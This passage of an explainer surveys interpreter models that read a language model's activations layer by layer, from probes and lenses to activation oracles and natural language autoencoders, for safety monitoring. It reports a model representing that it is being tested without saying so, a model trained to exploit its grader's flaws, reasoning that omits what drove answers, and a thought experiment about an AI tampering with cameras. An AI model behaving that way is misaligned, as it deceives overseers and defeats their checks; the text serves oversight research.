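# Interpreter models that read a larger model's internal activations at each stage of inference

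## What an interpreter model is, and what counts as a stage of inference

An interpreter model is a machine-learning model that researchers train to read another model's activations. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a large language model produces as it runs, and they encode what it has computed so far. People cannot make sense of these numbers by looking at them, so an interpreter model takes some of them as input and turns them into a label, a few words, an answer to a question or a short description in English. The model under inspection is the *target model*, and the interpreter is the *reader*.

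Interest in readers comes mainly from AI safety. Developers already monitor what their models write, but that text is an incomplete record of the computation behind it. Most of the work on readers dates from 2025 and 2026, and it ranges from small classifiers that detect one property to language models that write a paragraph about a single activation. The most ambitious version puts readers at every stage of inference, the process of running a trained model to get an output. What counts as a stage depends on how a language model produces text.

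### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The explainer *J-Space* (2026) follows the unfinished sentence "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" through one of them, an open 34-layer model from Google's Gemma family.

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a vector, and the vectors pass up through the 34 layers. Inside a layer, an attention step brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a second step then processes each vector separately. Both steps add their result to the vector, which researchers call the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. The vector encodes little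 more than the token itself at the bottom of the stack, and at the top one fixed matrix turns it into a score for every token that could come next.

An activation here is the value of this vector at one layer for one token, usually several thousand numbers. The spider sentence has eight tokens and the model has 34 layers, so the model computes 272 activations for the sentence before writing anything.

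A single number in that list rarely encodes a concept by itself. Usually many numbers encode it together, and each of them also helps encode unrelated things. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction, a vector that strengthens the concept in the model's behaviour when added to the activation and weakens it when removed. A property encoded this way is called a feature. Features range from simple properties, such as a word's part of speech or the length of a line in characters, to more abstract ones, such as being in a test.

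To continue the spider sentence sensibly, the model needs the concept of a spider, which the text never names. *J-Space* looks for this concept with two simple readers at the last token. The logit lens, which applies the model's final decoding step to an earlier layer, gives vague continuations such as "been" and "not" in the lower layers of the range examined. It gives "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The Jacobian lens, which first corrects for the average effect of the remaining layers, produces "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it top from layer 22 to 24, then shifts towards "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. What the model appears to represent therefore depends on both the layer and the reader. An intervention on a similar prompt shows that the hidden concept affects the output. When Anthropic's researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction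 inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, its answer changed from 8 to 6.

The model first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, although information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. It then writes the reply in a loop, picking a token, appending it, and running the layers for the new position while reusing stored results for the earlier ones. In the Gemma model, a 500-token reply adds 17,000 activations to those of the prompt. The timing matters for anyone who wants to intervene, because the prompt's activations all exist before the reply begins, while the reply's activations arrive one token at a time.

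### Three senses of "stage"

A stage is a point at which someone could place a reader, and people use the word in three ways.

*Depth* means the layer being read, and it can determine whether a reader finds a given piece of information. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the model that graded it. A reader placed just before the middle layer produced descriptions that mentioned the grading model's biases. Readers placed two-thirds of the way through the layers did not mention those biases, but they often named the habits that the training had instilled.

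*Position* means the token at which the interpreter reads the activations. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of prompt injection, an attack that hides an instruction inside a document. Across four target models, descriptions of activations inside the hidden instruction mentioned the attack 13 to 66 times as often as descriptions of activations elsewhere in the transcript.

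In the remaining sense, a stage is a *step of the surrounding system*. A deployed system usually checks the incoming request, runs the model, perhaps calls outside tools, and checks the reply before a user sees it. An interpreter model could supply evidence to any of these steps. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a study of language models in medicine, gives a reason to care about the early ones. In that study, readings of the activations described an overtly unsafe clinical request as harmful before the model had committed to a refusal.

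The senses combine, since a reader at the input check still has to read some layer at some token. The sections on simple readers, on feeding activations into a language model, and on reading several layers and tokens mainly concern depth, though the last also covers position. The methods in the three sections on training mostly hold depth fixed and vary the token. Position is also the main concern in the sections on false statements, on comparison with the visible text, and on audits. The system sense matters most for readers that run beside a live model.

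### What the design consists of

The software copies activations from the target model as it runs, without changing its computation, and passes them to a reader. The simplest reader is a probe, a small classifier that gives one score for one property. More complex readers are themselves language models. An activation oracle receives activations and answers questions about them in words. A natural language autoencoder pairs a model that describes an activation with another that rebuilds the activation from the description.

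An interpreter model, or reader, is seldom much smaller than the target model it reads. A language-model reader usually starts as a copy of its target, partly because the target's activation vectors then have the right length and the copy's weights already work with activations of that kind. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), the reader and target share all their weights except for two adapters, which are small sets of added weights that training adjusts while the rest stay frozen. Sharing weights saves memory, but running the reader still takes a lot of computation because each answer passes through a network of the target's full size.

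A designer who wants to cover several stages can train a separate interpreter for each or share one across them. The oracle in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* points towards sharing, since the first line of its prompt gives the number of the layer the activations came from. Each natural language autoencoder pair released so far is trained for one layer of one model.

### Why written reasoning is not enough

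The reasoning that many current models write out before they answer can omit or misstate what drove the answer, although it is much simpler to read than activations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which models' explanations systematically failed to describe the factors behind their decisions.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) studies an extreme case, in which a model computes while processing filler tokens, symbols with no informative content. On problems that combined two facts, the residual stream encoded one fact early in the filler, the other later, and their sum in the late layers just before the answer. Someone reading the text would have seen only filler, but the researchers could recover the intermediate values and, when the answer was wrong, tell where the calculation had failed.

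In a setting closer to practice than filler, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic examined whether Claude Opus 4.6 represents that it is being tested without writing so. They took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description of the activation at each, and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, which they treat as the approximate noise level. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model's own text never mentioned a test.

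No one can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers checked these readings indirectly. Pushing the activations towards or away from a representation of testing moved the readings in the expected direction, and rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower them. These results support using the readings to compare evaluations, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show that a rate of 20% corresponds to any particular degree of belief.

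Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on simply asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. First, a follow-up question lets the model go over the whole conversation again and draw a conclusion it had not drawn while answering, whereas a reader with a single activation has much less to draw new conclusions from. Second, the answer is only as reliable as the model's honesty, which is in doubt. They describe the first reason as speculation. A reader is also a trained language model, and it can state things that the activation does not support. *What the model knows but does not say* repeats a warning from an earlier evaluation that a reader's output may reflect the reader's own knowledge and nothing in the target model. If someone can name a property in advance, a probe may also be able to detect it with less room for invention. The case for language-model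 readers is strongest when nobody knows beforehand what to look for.

### Where the idea came from

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the clearest early statement of the idea as a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor network forecasts what the cameras will show if the system carries out a plan, and the system picks plans whose forecasts look good to people. Some plans would tamper with the camera and still have forecasts that look fine, even though the network must in some form represent the tampering to forecast the picture correctly. They proposed adding a "reporter", a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

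People can train a reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Christiano and colleagues found that two quite different reporters would do equally well in this training, a problem the field still faces. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the reporter is needed. Mistakes in the human labels make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and so fits the training data better. Language-model readers have a closely related problem called text inversion, where the reader reconstructs the nearby text from the activation and reasons from that text, adding nothing about the target's state.

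The 2021 reporter was an extra part of the predictor, but later designs made it a separate model. In 2023 Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed what they called a Consistency Lens, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit in their acknowledgements as an independent design similar to the natural language autoencoder. Such designs are attractive because rebuilding an activation requires no human answers, so training can go beyond the cases people understand. However, the rebuilding objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable.

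Other groups started from existing language models. In 2023, researchers had GPT-4 write explanations of single neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. Two 2024 methods, SelfIE and Patchscopes, inserted an activation into an ordinary language model and prompted that model to describe what the activation contained, with no further training. In *Meta-Models* (2024), Costarelli, Allen and colleagues did train their reader, Microsoft's phi-2, which was smaller than its target, Llama-3.1-8B, and from an unrelated family. They captured the target's activations at one token from every fourth layer, substituted them for placeholder tokens in phi-2's prompt, and trained phi-2 to answer yes-or-no questions about sentiment, emotion and language. They then tested whether phi-2 could tell if the target was lying, which it had not been trained to do.

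A reader trained on sentiment alone reached about 0.75 accuracy, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With emotion and language data added, accuracy fell to just above chance. Each figure averages only two runs, too few to rank the training sets reliably. The experiment still supports the narrower claim that training on harmless properties can sometimes carry over to a safety-relevant one, even between models from different developers.

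Puglisi, Valdés and Metzger (*Neurons to Words*, AAAI 2025) tried a far simpler target, the first layer of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They encoded its 1,568 activation values as letters, from "z" for zero to "v" for very high, and trained two language models to name the shapes in the image from the letters alone. Both reached 80% accuracy on synthetic images. They suggest running several interpreters in parallel to get a more consistent and complete description, and argue that an overseer should at least match the computational complexity of the system it oversees. Their interpreters were many times larger than the network they read, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the two are close in size.

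The researcher Jacob Steinhardt made the general argument for this line of work in late 2025, in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*. He was responding to a dispute among people who study the insides of neural networks. Some want a complete account built up from the smallest parts, which Steinhardt considers indirect and possibly unattainable. Others want tools that work on measurable safety problems, an approach he thinks neglects how networks compose simple pieces into complicated behaviour. He proposes training an AI assistant to do the interpreting. The assistant would be trained at large scale on a task, such as predicting the result of an intervention, that it could not do well without learning something important about the target's internals. Researchers would then extract the assistant's knowledge in a form people can use, for instance by forcing it through a short list of concepts.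 More computing power and data should give a better assistant, which is not true of methods that depend on expert labour.

The argument depends on the choice of task. Steinhardt writes that the assistant "presumably" reaches a full understanding of the target as data and model size grow. But if an assistant can score well on the task without that understanding, training may produce one that does, as the human simulator illustrates. Steinhardt proposes having assistants make claims that people can test, which helps with claims about behaviour but less with claims about an internal state that nobody can observe.

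### How far anyone has built it

Simple tools can already read activations at every layer and token. The Jacobian lens needs one fitted matrix per layer, and the viewer that Anthropic's researchers built for it shows the top-ranked word for each layer and token. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, these words are mostly noise. Even at its best, the lens produces only a ranked list of vocabulary items, not a statement.

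Language-model readers cover much less, and most take their input from a single layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The readers they released for four open models use a similar depth, from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B to layer 53 of Llama-3.3-70B. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), the oracle receives an activation for every token of the input, all from layer 18.

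Some studies give the interpreter activations from different depths, one depth at a time. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses activations from 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through the model's layers. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports trials at six layers of Qwen3-4B, from layer 3 to layer 33. The interpreter extracted some information from every layer and generally did better with the middle and late ones. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tried SelfIE and Patchscopes on only the last token's activations at a range of layers, then kept the layer that scored best.

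A few designs read several layers together. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, gave their oracle more layers as one of four changes, which together improved its capabilities only marginally. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the most layers. Their reader receives 28 activations for one token, one from each of layers 8 to 35 of Qwen3-8B, and a variant adds a weighted summary of the tokens before it. Training still rewards the reader's descriptions only for how well layer 24 can be rebuilt from them, and Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions may therefore omit useful information from other layers.

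Torrielli and colleagues came closest to full coverage of token positions. They generated a description at every token of their stored transcripts, 4.7 million in all, but at only one layer per model, and they call the practice impractical for live monitoring. Their interpreter models generated about 130 tokens per activation. At that rate, describing all 272 activations of the spider sentence would take about 35,000 tokens before the target model produced its next word.

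No work published up to early December 2026 appears to describe a language model that reads every layer of a running model at every token, and such a reader may not be needed. Torrielli and colleagues found that on three of their four datasets, describing 5% of positions, chosen by their place in the chat, was nearly as likely to produce at least one description of the threat as describing all of them. On the fourth, a collection of lies, the evidence was scattered across the whole conversation, and describing 5% of positions achieved only 81% of the success rate of describing them all.

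## Simple readers that can sit at every layer

Five kinds of reader need little enough compute to run at every layer of a target model: linear probes, logit lenses, tuned lenses, Jacobian lenses and sparse autoencoders. Each multiplies an activation by one or two matrices and scores every item on a fixed list. The items may be labels that a researcher chose, tokens in the target's vocabulary, or features that a training procedure found. In the formulas, h is the activation at one layer for one token.

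### Linear probes

The oldest of the five comes from work on image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, left a trained network unchanged and fitted a separate classifier to the activations of each layer:

p = softmax(W h + b)

The matrix W and the vector b turn the activation into one score per label, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b so that the probabilities match the correct labels as closely as possible. Training a classifier this simple cannot get stuck at a second-best solution, so a difference between two layers' probes comes from the layers, not from an unlucky training run. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once.

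In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, a probe on the raw input was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% at the first layer probed and 31% at the last, and it fell at almost every step between. The later layers cannot contain more information about the photograph than the pixels did, but they arrange it so that a linear classifier can pick out the category. A probe's accuracy therefore measures how accessible a property is at a layer. If a probe fails, the layer may still contain the information in a form that the probe cannot extract.

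In language models, researchers often train a probe for a single yes-or-no property, which reduces W to one direction and the output to one number. To find the unnamed spider in the sentence about webs, someone would first have to think of spiders, collect texts that do and do not involve them, and train a probe at each layer. Detecting another animal, such as an ant, would require new probes. Probes are still widely used, including in deployed systems, because many safety questions concern a property that someone can name in advance.

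### Lenses

A lens needs no labelled examples, because its list is the target's own vocabulary. In the formulas below, U is the fixed matrix that turns the final layer's vector into next-token scores. In *interpreting GPT*, a blog post from 2020, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applied it to earlier layers of GPT-2:

logit lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(h))

Here "norm" is a rescaling step that the model applies before multiplying by U. The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. In later layers, the top word was often wrong but of a sensible kind, then settled towards the model's actual prediction. For example, after the words "model with 175", which the real text continued with "billion", the lens gave "million" at some middle layers before changing to a comma. Nostalgebraist's explanation was that each layer only adds to the running vector, so there is little reason for the coordinates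 to change from one layer to the next.

That explanation holds less well for other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the lens's top word for BLOOM and OPT 125M was often just the input token in more than half the layers. The lens also systematically favoured some words. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average word probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family differ by 0.0068 bits.

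Belrose and colleagues corrected for the change of coordinates by training a matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(A h + b))

Training pushes this output towards the model's final-layer prediction, which serves as the label. The tuned lens came much closer to that prediction than the logit lens did. A lens trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on neighbouring layers, and a lens trained on a base model also worked on a fine-tuned version of it.

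Matching the final prediction is the wrong goal, though, for someone who wants to know what a layer contains. A tuned lens scores well if it can predict the answer from early hints, even if the model hasn't computed the answer yet. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic study, found that in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the trained matrix contributes almost nothing, and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage comes from the constant b, which is the same for every input.

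The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from the same study, replaces the trained matrix with a measured one. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each number in an output changes when each number in an input changes slightly. If z is the vector at the final layer, the matrix for a given layer is

J = average of ∂z(t′) / ∂h(t)

where the average covers a sample of prompts, every token position t, and every position t′ at or after t. The readout is then

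J-lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J h))

Setting J to the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, gives the logit lens. A Jacobian from one prompt mixes a general tendency to make the model say a word with the particular use of that word in that prompt. Averaging over 1,000 prompts keeps mostly the general tendency.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written by an outside researcher at Anthropic's request, explains why the J-lens works. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it immediately retrieves "basketball", although that is unlikely to be the next word. A lens that covers only the next word can miss this, but the J-lens also counts effects on later words. In Anthropic's tests, versions of the J-lens that counted only effects at the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. According to the review, the J-lens also differs from the tuned lens,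 which fits a matrix to the model's final output and so picks up everything that tends to follow from a concept, including conclusions the model has not yet computed. The J-lens uses a derivative, which measures the effect of a nudge too small to set off that further computation.

The J-lens is an approximation because it treats everything the model does after a given layer as one fixed linear step. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse the readout as an average over expected future outputs, and separate it into predictions of the next few words and a small number of concepts. They report that this separation makes the correct intermediate concepts easier to recover.

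Fitting one takes little data and compute. In Anthropic's tests, ten prompts were enough to beat the other two lenses. The reviewer's team used 25 for Qwen 3.6 27B and reproduced several of the main experiments. They also fitted a lens to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour on eight graphics processors, using only four prompts, and checked it lightly. Results on small models are less clear. *J-Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a failed replication on GPT-2, and Anthropic's researchers say they do not know how the structure they found depends on model size.

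### A two-step question, layer by layer

Anthropic's version of the spider question reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, as in the Gemma model described earlier, the J-lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word isn't in the prompt.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a fuller sequence for a question of the same form, whose unstated middle term is Mars and whose answer is "red". It numbers layers by depth, from 0 at the bottom to 100 at the top. Going up the layers, the J-lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it produces fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onwards. Someone using only the tuned lens could easily conclude that the model had the answer by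 layer 38, without the intermediate step of Mars.

An arithmetic problem shows the order of the steps more clearly. Claude Opus 4.5 received "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and answered 49 without writing out any steps. In the J-lens, the first intermediate value, 21, reached the top rank at around layer 71. The second, 42, did so about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, did so only in the final layers.

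Anthropic's researchers then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known middle terms. The J-lens recovered the terms best on all six, though its lead over the logit lens on two-step factual questions was modest. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on two of the sets. The researchers write that the tuned lens has given them no useful signal beyond the other two, but that they still find the logit lens very useful in practice. The tuned lens is still the best of the three at predicting the model's output from an early layer, which is what Belrose and colleagues trained it to do.

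Even the J-lens is informative at only some layers. In Sonnet 4.5, it gives recognisable intermediate concepts from about layer 38 to layer 92. Above that range, it mostly shows the next word. Below it, the output is noisy, and Anthropic's researchers do not know whether this is because the early layers lack concepts the model could put into words or because the lens fails to read them. Using a J-lens at every layer would therefore leave more than a third of the model's depth largely unread.

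### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder builds its own list of features, with neither labels from people nor words from the vocabulary. It has two parts, which *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes in essentially this form:

f = ReLU(E h + b)

h′ = D f + c

The first line turns the activation into a much longer list f, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The second line rebuilds the activation from that list. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Training minimises

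|h − h′|² + λ · (sum of the entries of f)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises having many active features or strongly active ones, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. With a suitable λ, the autoencoder must reconstruct each activation from a few of its thousands or millions of features.

Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer and treat each token's activation as one training example. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) did this for all eight layers of a small model whose activations each have 896 numbers. The autoencoders ranged from 2,688 features in the bottom two layers to 4,480 in the top three. They kept only the 50 strongest features for each token and set the rest to zero, instead of relying on a sparsity penalty.

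An autoencoder's raw output is a list of feature numbers and strengths. To learn what a feature stands for, a person or a language model has to read the passages where it is most active and write a label. The label can be wrong even when the feature is real. However, an autoencoder can pick up properties that nobody would have thought to train a probe for. One feature in Sonnet 4.5 responds to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and another responds to the loop variable in code that counts down.

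No lens is likely to show such properties, because they do not correspond to any word. Anthropic's researchers compared the two methods and found that at most about 15% of a layer's features pointed clearly to a few vocabulary words, excluding features that simply cause the model to output a particular word. The reviewer expects autoencoders to capture more of the important concepts than the J-lens, along with many more unimportant ones, and considers the J-lens easier to train and use. Both methods are still in use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 describes autoencoders as valuable and presents a new version that works with averages over a whole turn of a conversation. The section on audits compares them with language-model readers.

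### What a fixed list leaves out

All five readers can only return items from their lists. The J-lens can only return concepts that the target's vocabulary covers with a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a person has to notice that they belong together. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot".

The model's vocabulary can also determine what researchers find. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". The reviewer's team found that this token and a few like it appeared in the J-lens when Qwen 3.6 27B read crossword clues, wordplay or an unexpected line break in a poem. Steering the model away from these tokens made it worse at working out what kind of text it was reading. The reviewer calls these results preliminary and suspects that models with mainly English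 vocabularies contain something similar that a lens cannot show because no single token stands for it.

Researchers can lengthen the list. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) adapted the J-lens to models that take images as well as text, and represented each concept by a set of tokens instead of one. Intervening on a concept generally had a stronger effect when the set was larger. Anthropic's researchers built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write passages that lead up to it, averaged the target model's activations at the end of those passages, and computed the direction that best separated these activations from those for other words. This worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, whereas the J-lens got much worse as words grew longer. But the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned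 lens does, and researchers still have to choose the words in advance.

A list of words, however long, does not show how the words relate to each other. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear while the model was recalling that spiders have eight legs or while it was checking a false claim about a different animal. A reader that writes sentences could in principle express the difference.

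### Encoded and used

Even when a reader correctly detects a concept in an activation, the model may not use it. Information is *encoded* in an activation if some reader can recover it, and *used* if changing it would change what the model does.

A probe can recover information that a network has not learned to use. Alain and Bengio attached probes to an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, whose weights were still random. A probe on the input misclassified 8% of the digits, while probes on the later layers misclassified only about 2%. Something similar can happen in trained models. Huang and Wang cite earlier work in which models answered questions about an image wrongly even though a reader could recover the necessary information from their activations.

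Researchers test whether a model uses a concept by changing how strongly the concept is represented in its activations and observing the output. To change the spider answer from 8 to 6, Anthropic's researchers measured how strongly each activation pointed along the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts at every token and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new middle term in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

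Swapping the middle terms took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers. This is evidence against the objection that the "spider" direction might already contain a little of "8", so that swapping it changes the answer directly. If that were so, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The reviewer finds this convincing, but reports that the two swaps worked about equally well for some prompts in the Qwen replication.

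The same method shows that a model can use a concept for one task but not for another. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens whatever task the researchers gave it. They then replaced that concept with "French". The model now named French as the passage's language, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

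A model can also use information that the lens does not show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the line in about the right place, so it must have kept track of the length. Yet no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. The same swap then changed its answer to 65.

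A related problem with probes is that the direction that best detects a concept can differ from the one the model uses. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers computed a probe direction for each middle term from average activations, without using the J-lens. They then split it into a part made of J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it as intended in 28% of trials, and in just 6% when the researchers also held the J-lens part fixed, so most of what the probe had picked up had little effect on the answer.

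Interventions can mislead too. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps between number words worked in none of 48. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the J-lens directions for numbers may be inaccurate, and the experiment cannot show which. The reviewer also warns that when the model writes a long response, removing the direction for a word may simply stop the model from writing that word, which changes everything it writes afterwards. For these reasons, the reviewer recommends the J-lens mainly for generating hypotheses about why a model did something, and wants more data on its false positives before relying on it to confirm those hypotheses.

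## Feeding activations into a language model that reads them

A language model can write sentences that a fixed list does not contain. It normally takes text as input and converts each token into a vector, so software can replace one of those vectors with another model's activation. Researchers call this injection.

To read the Gemma model's activation at the last token of the spider sentence, a researcher runs Gemma on the sentence and saves the vector for that token at one layer. The researcher then writes a prompt for the reader that includes a placeholder, a token with no useful meaning, such as "?" or "x". When the reader runs on this prompt, the saved vector is inserted at the placeholder's position, usually at the embedding (the vector a token starts with) or after one of the first layers. The reader's attention steps carry information from that position to later tokens, and the reader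 generates its answer one token at a time, as it would for any prompt.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt with the layer number, one placeholder per activation and a question, as in "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a fixed prompt with no question in their natural language autoencoder. They tell the reader model that it is a "meticulous AI researcher", put the vector between two tags, and ask for four or five text snippets that describe the vector.

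### Patchscopes: injection without training

The simplest reader is an ordinary language model with no extra training. *Patchscopes* (2024) showed that many existing tools are versions of one operation:

reader's vector at layer ℓ*, token i* ← f(h)

Here h is the saved activation, and f either leaves it unchanged or translates it for a different layer or model. The user chooses the reader model, its prompt, and the layer and token where the vector goes in. The logit lens is the case where f leaves h unchanged and the vector goes straight to the last layer of the same model.

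In *Patchscopes*, a Google Research post about the same work, Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024) use the prompt "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?". A model that continues the pattern will repeat whatever replaces the question mark. They took the activation for "It" from the text "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret…" and inserted it there. With the activation from the fourth layer, the model wrote "Patchscopes", so by that layer the activation already encoded what "It" referred to. From layer 10 onwards, the same kind of prompt also recovered the model's eventual next word more often than the logit lens and the tuned lens did.

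In *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) used injection to find the layers at which a model identifies what a name refers to. In "Diana, Princess of Wales", for example, "Diana" alone could mean the Roman goddess. They saved the activation for "Wales" at every layer of a 40-layer model and inserted each one into the first layer of the same model, at the end of a list of names with descriptions, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor". The model continued the list by describing the inserted vector, and another language model scored the description against Wikipedia. Across many names, the model usually identified the right entity below layer 20. The descriptions reflected more of the name at each successive layer, starting with its last word.

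The reader in this experiment never receives the rest of the name as text, so any trace of "Diana" or "Princess" must come from the activation. But the reader can supply facts about Princess Diana from its own weights, so the result shows the layer at which the activation identifies the person, but not how much of the description the activation encodes.

Hussein and colleagues also compared injection with probes on eight tasks, such as naming a country's largest city. Injection did better at the early layers on seven of the eight, and probes did better at some later layers on four tasks. The scoring favoured injection, because an answer counted as correct if it appeared in any of the first 20 outputs for any insertion layer.

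If the reader model is not trained for the task, the results depend heavily on the set-up. Hussein and colleagues suggest starting by inserting the activation at the same layer it was saved from, and moving to an earlier layer for longer, open-ended answers. Inserting at late layers tends to work poorly, probably because the model has by then moved from interpreting its input to choosing its next word. Training makes the reader less sensitive to these choices, but the designer still has to decide how to insert the vector.

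### Replacing the placeholder or adding to it

The two main designs use different formulas. In both, v is the target's activation, and vertical bars around a vector mean its length, or norm.

The natural language autoencoder discards the placeholder's embedding e and puts a rescaled activation in its place:

e′ = α · v / |v|

The activation oracle keeps the placeholder's vector h as it stands after the reader's second layer, and adds the activation to it at the same length:

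h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

An activation with only two numbers, v = (30, 40), has length 50, and dividing by 50 gives its direction, (0.6, 0.8). If α is 60, the replacement rule inserts 60 × (0.6, 0.8) = (36, 48), whatever the placeholder's embedding was. If the placeholder's vector is (4, −3), which has length 5, the addition rule adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to it and gives (7, 1). The placeholder and the activation therefore contribute vectors of equal length to the sum. Both rules keep the activation's direction and discard its length, so an activation of (3, 4) would give the same results as (30, 40).

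Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their reader was sensitive to the scale α. To choose it, they trained readers at several scales, once with the correct descriptions and once with shuffled ones, and looked for the scale with the largest gap in final error between the two. A large gap means the reader is getting useful information from the vector. As a rule of thumb, they set α near the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the target's layer, which is much longer than a normal token embedding. They suspect that a long vector passes through the reader's early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers whose weights can process activations of that kind. In informal trials, a learned linear transformation with an added constant worked slightly better than a fixed α, and they weakly recommend it for future readers.

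Karvonen and colleagues chose addition because replacement had caused problems in training. The vectors at the placeholder positions grew about 20-fold when injected after the first layer and about 100,000-fold after the second. Addition with matched lengths solved the problem. It also lets one oracle accept vectors from different sources, such as single activations, differences between two activations, or sparse autoencoder features, without a separate scale for each. With addition, the choice between the first and second layer made no clear difference to training in two smaller models, but in Llama-3.3-70B, injecting after the first layer lowered performance by 1% to 11%.

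Bauer and colleagues tried both rules on Qwen3-8B, and every run with replacement did significantly worse than addition, though they did not run a controlled comparison. They suggest that the embedding has a different coordinate system from the later layers, whereas the vectors after the second layer already resemble the activations being inserted. The result may also depend on how much of the reader is trained. Karvonen and colleagues trained only small adapters on their open models, and expected these to cope better with an injection point further from the embedding. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they trained all the weights and used a form of replacement with a constant scale. Replacement can work, but the evidence favours addition for training an adapter on an open model.

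Bauer and colleagues also doubled the strength of the added vector. In the example above, this adds (6, 8) and gives (10, 5), so the activation contributes twice as much as the placeholder. Overall performance rose only slightly, but the score for avoiding false statements rose from 79% to 85%. They suggest that a whole answer rarely depends on one token in ordinary text, so a pretrained model may give the placeholder too little weight unless its vector is unusually long.

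### A copy of the target or a different model

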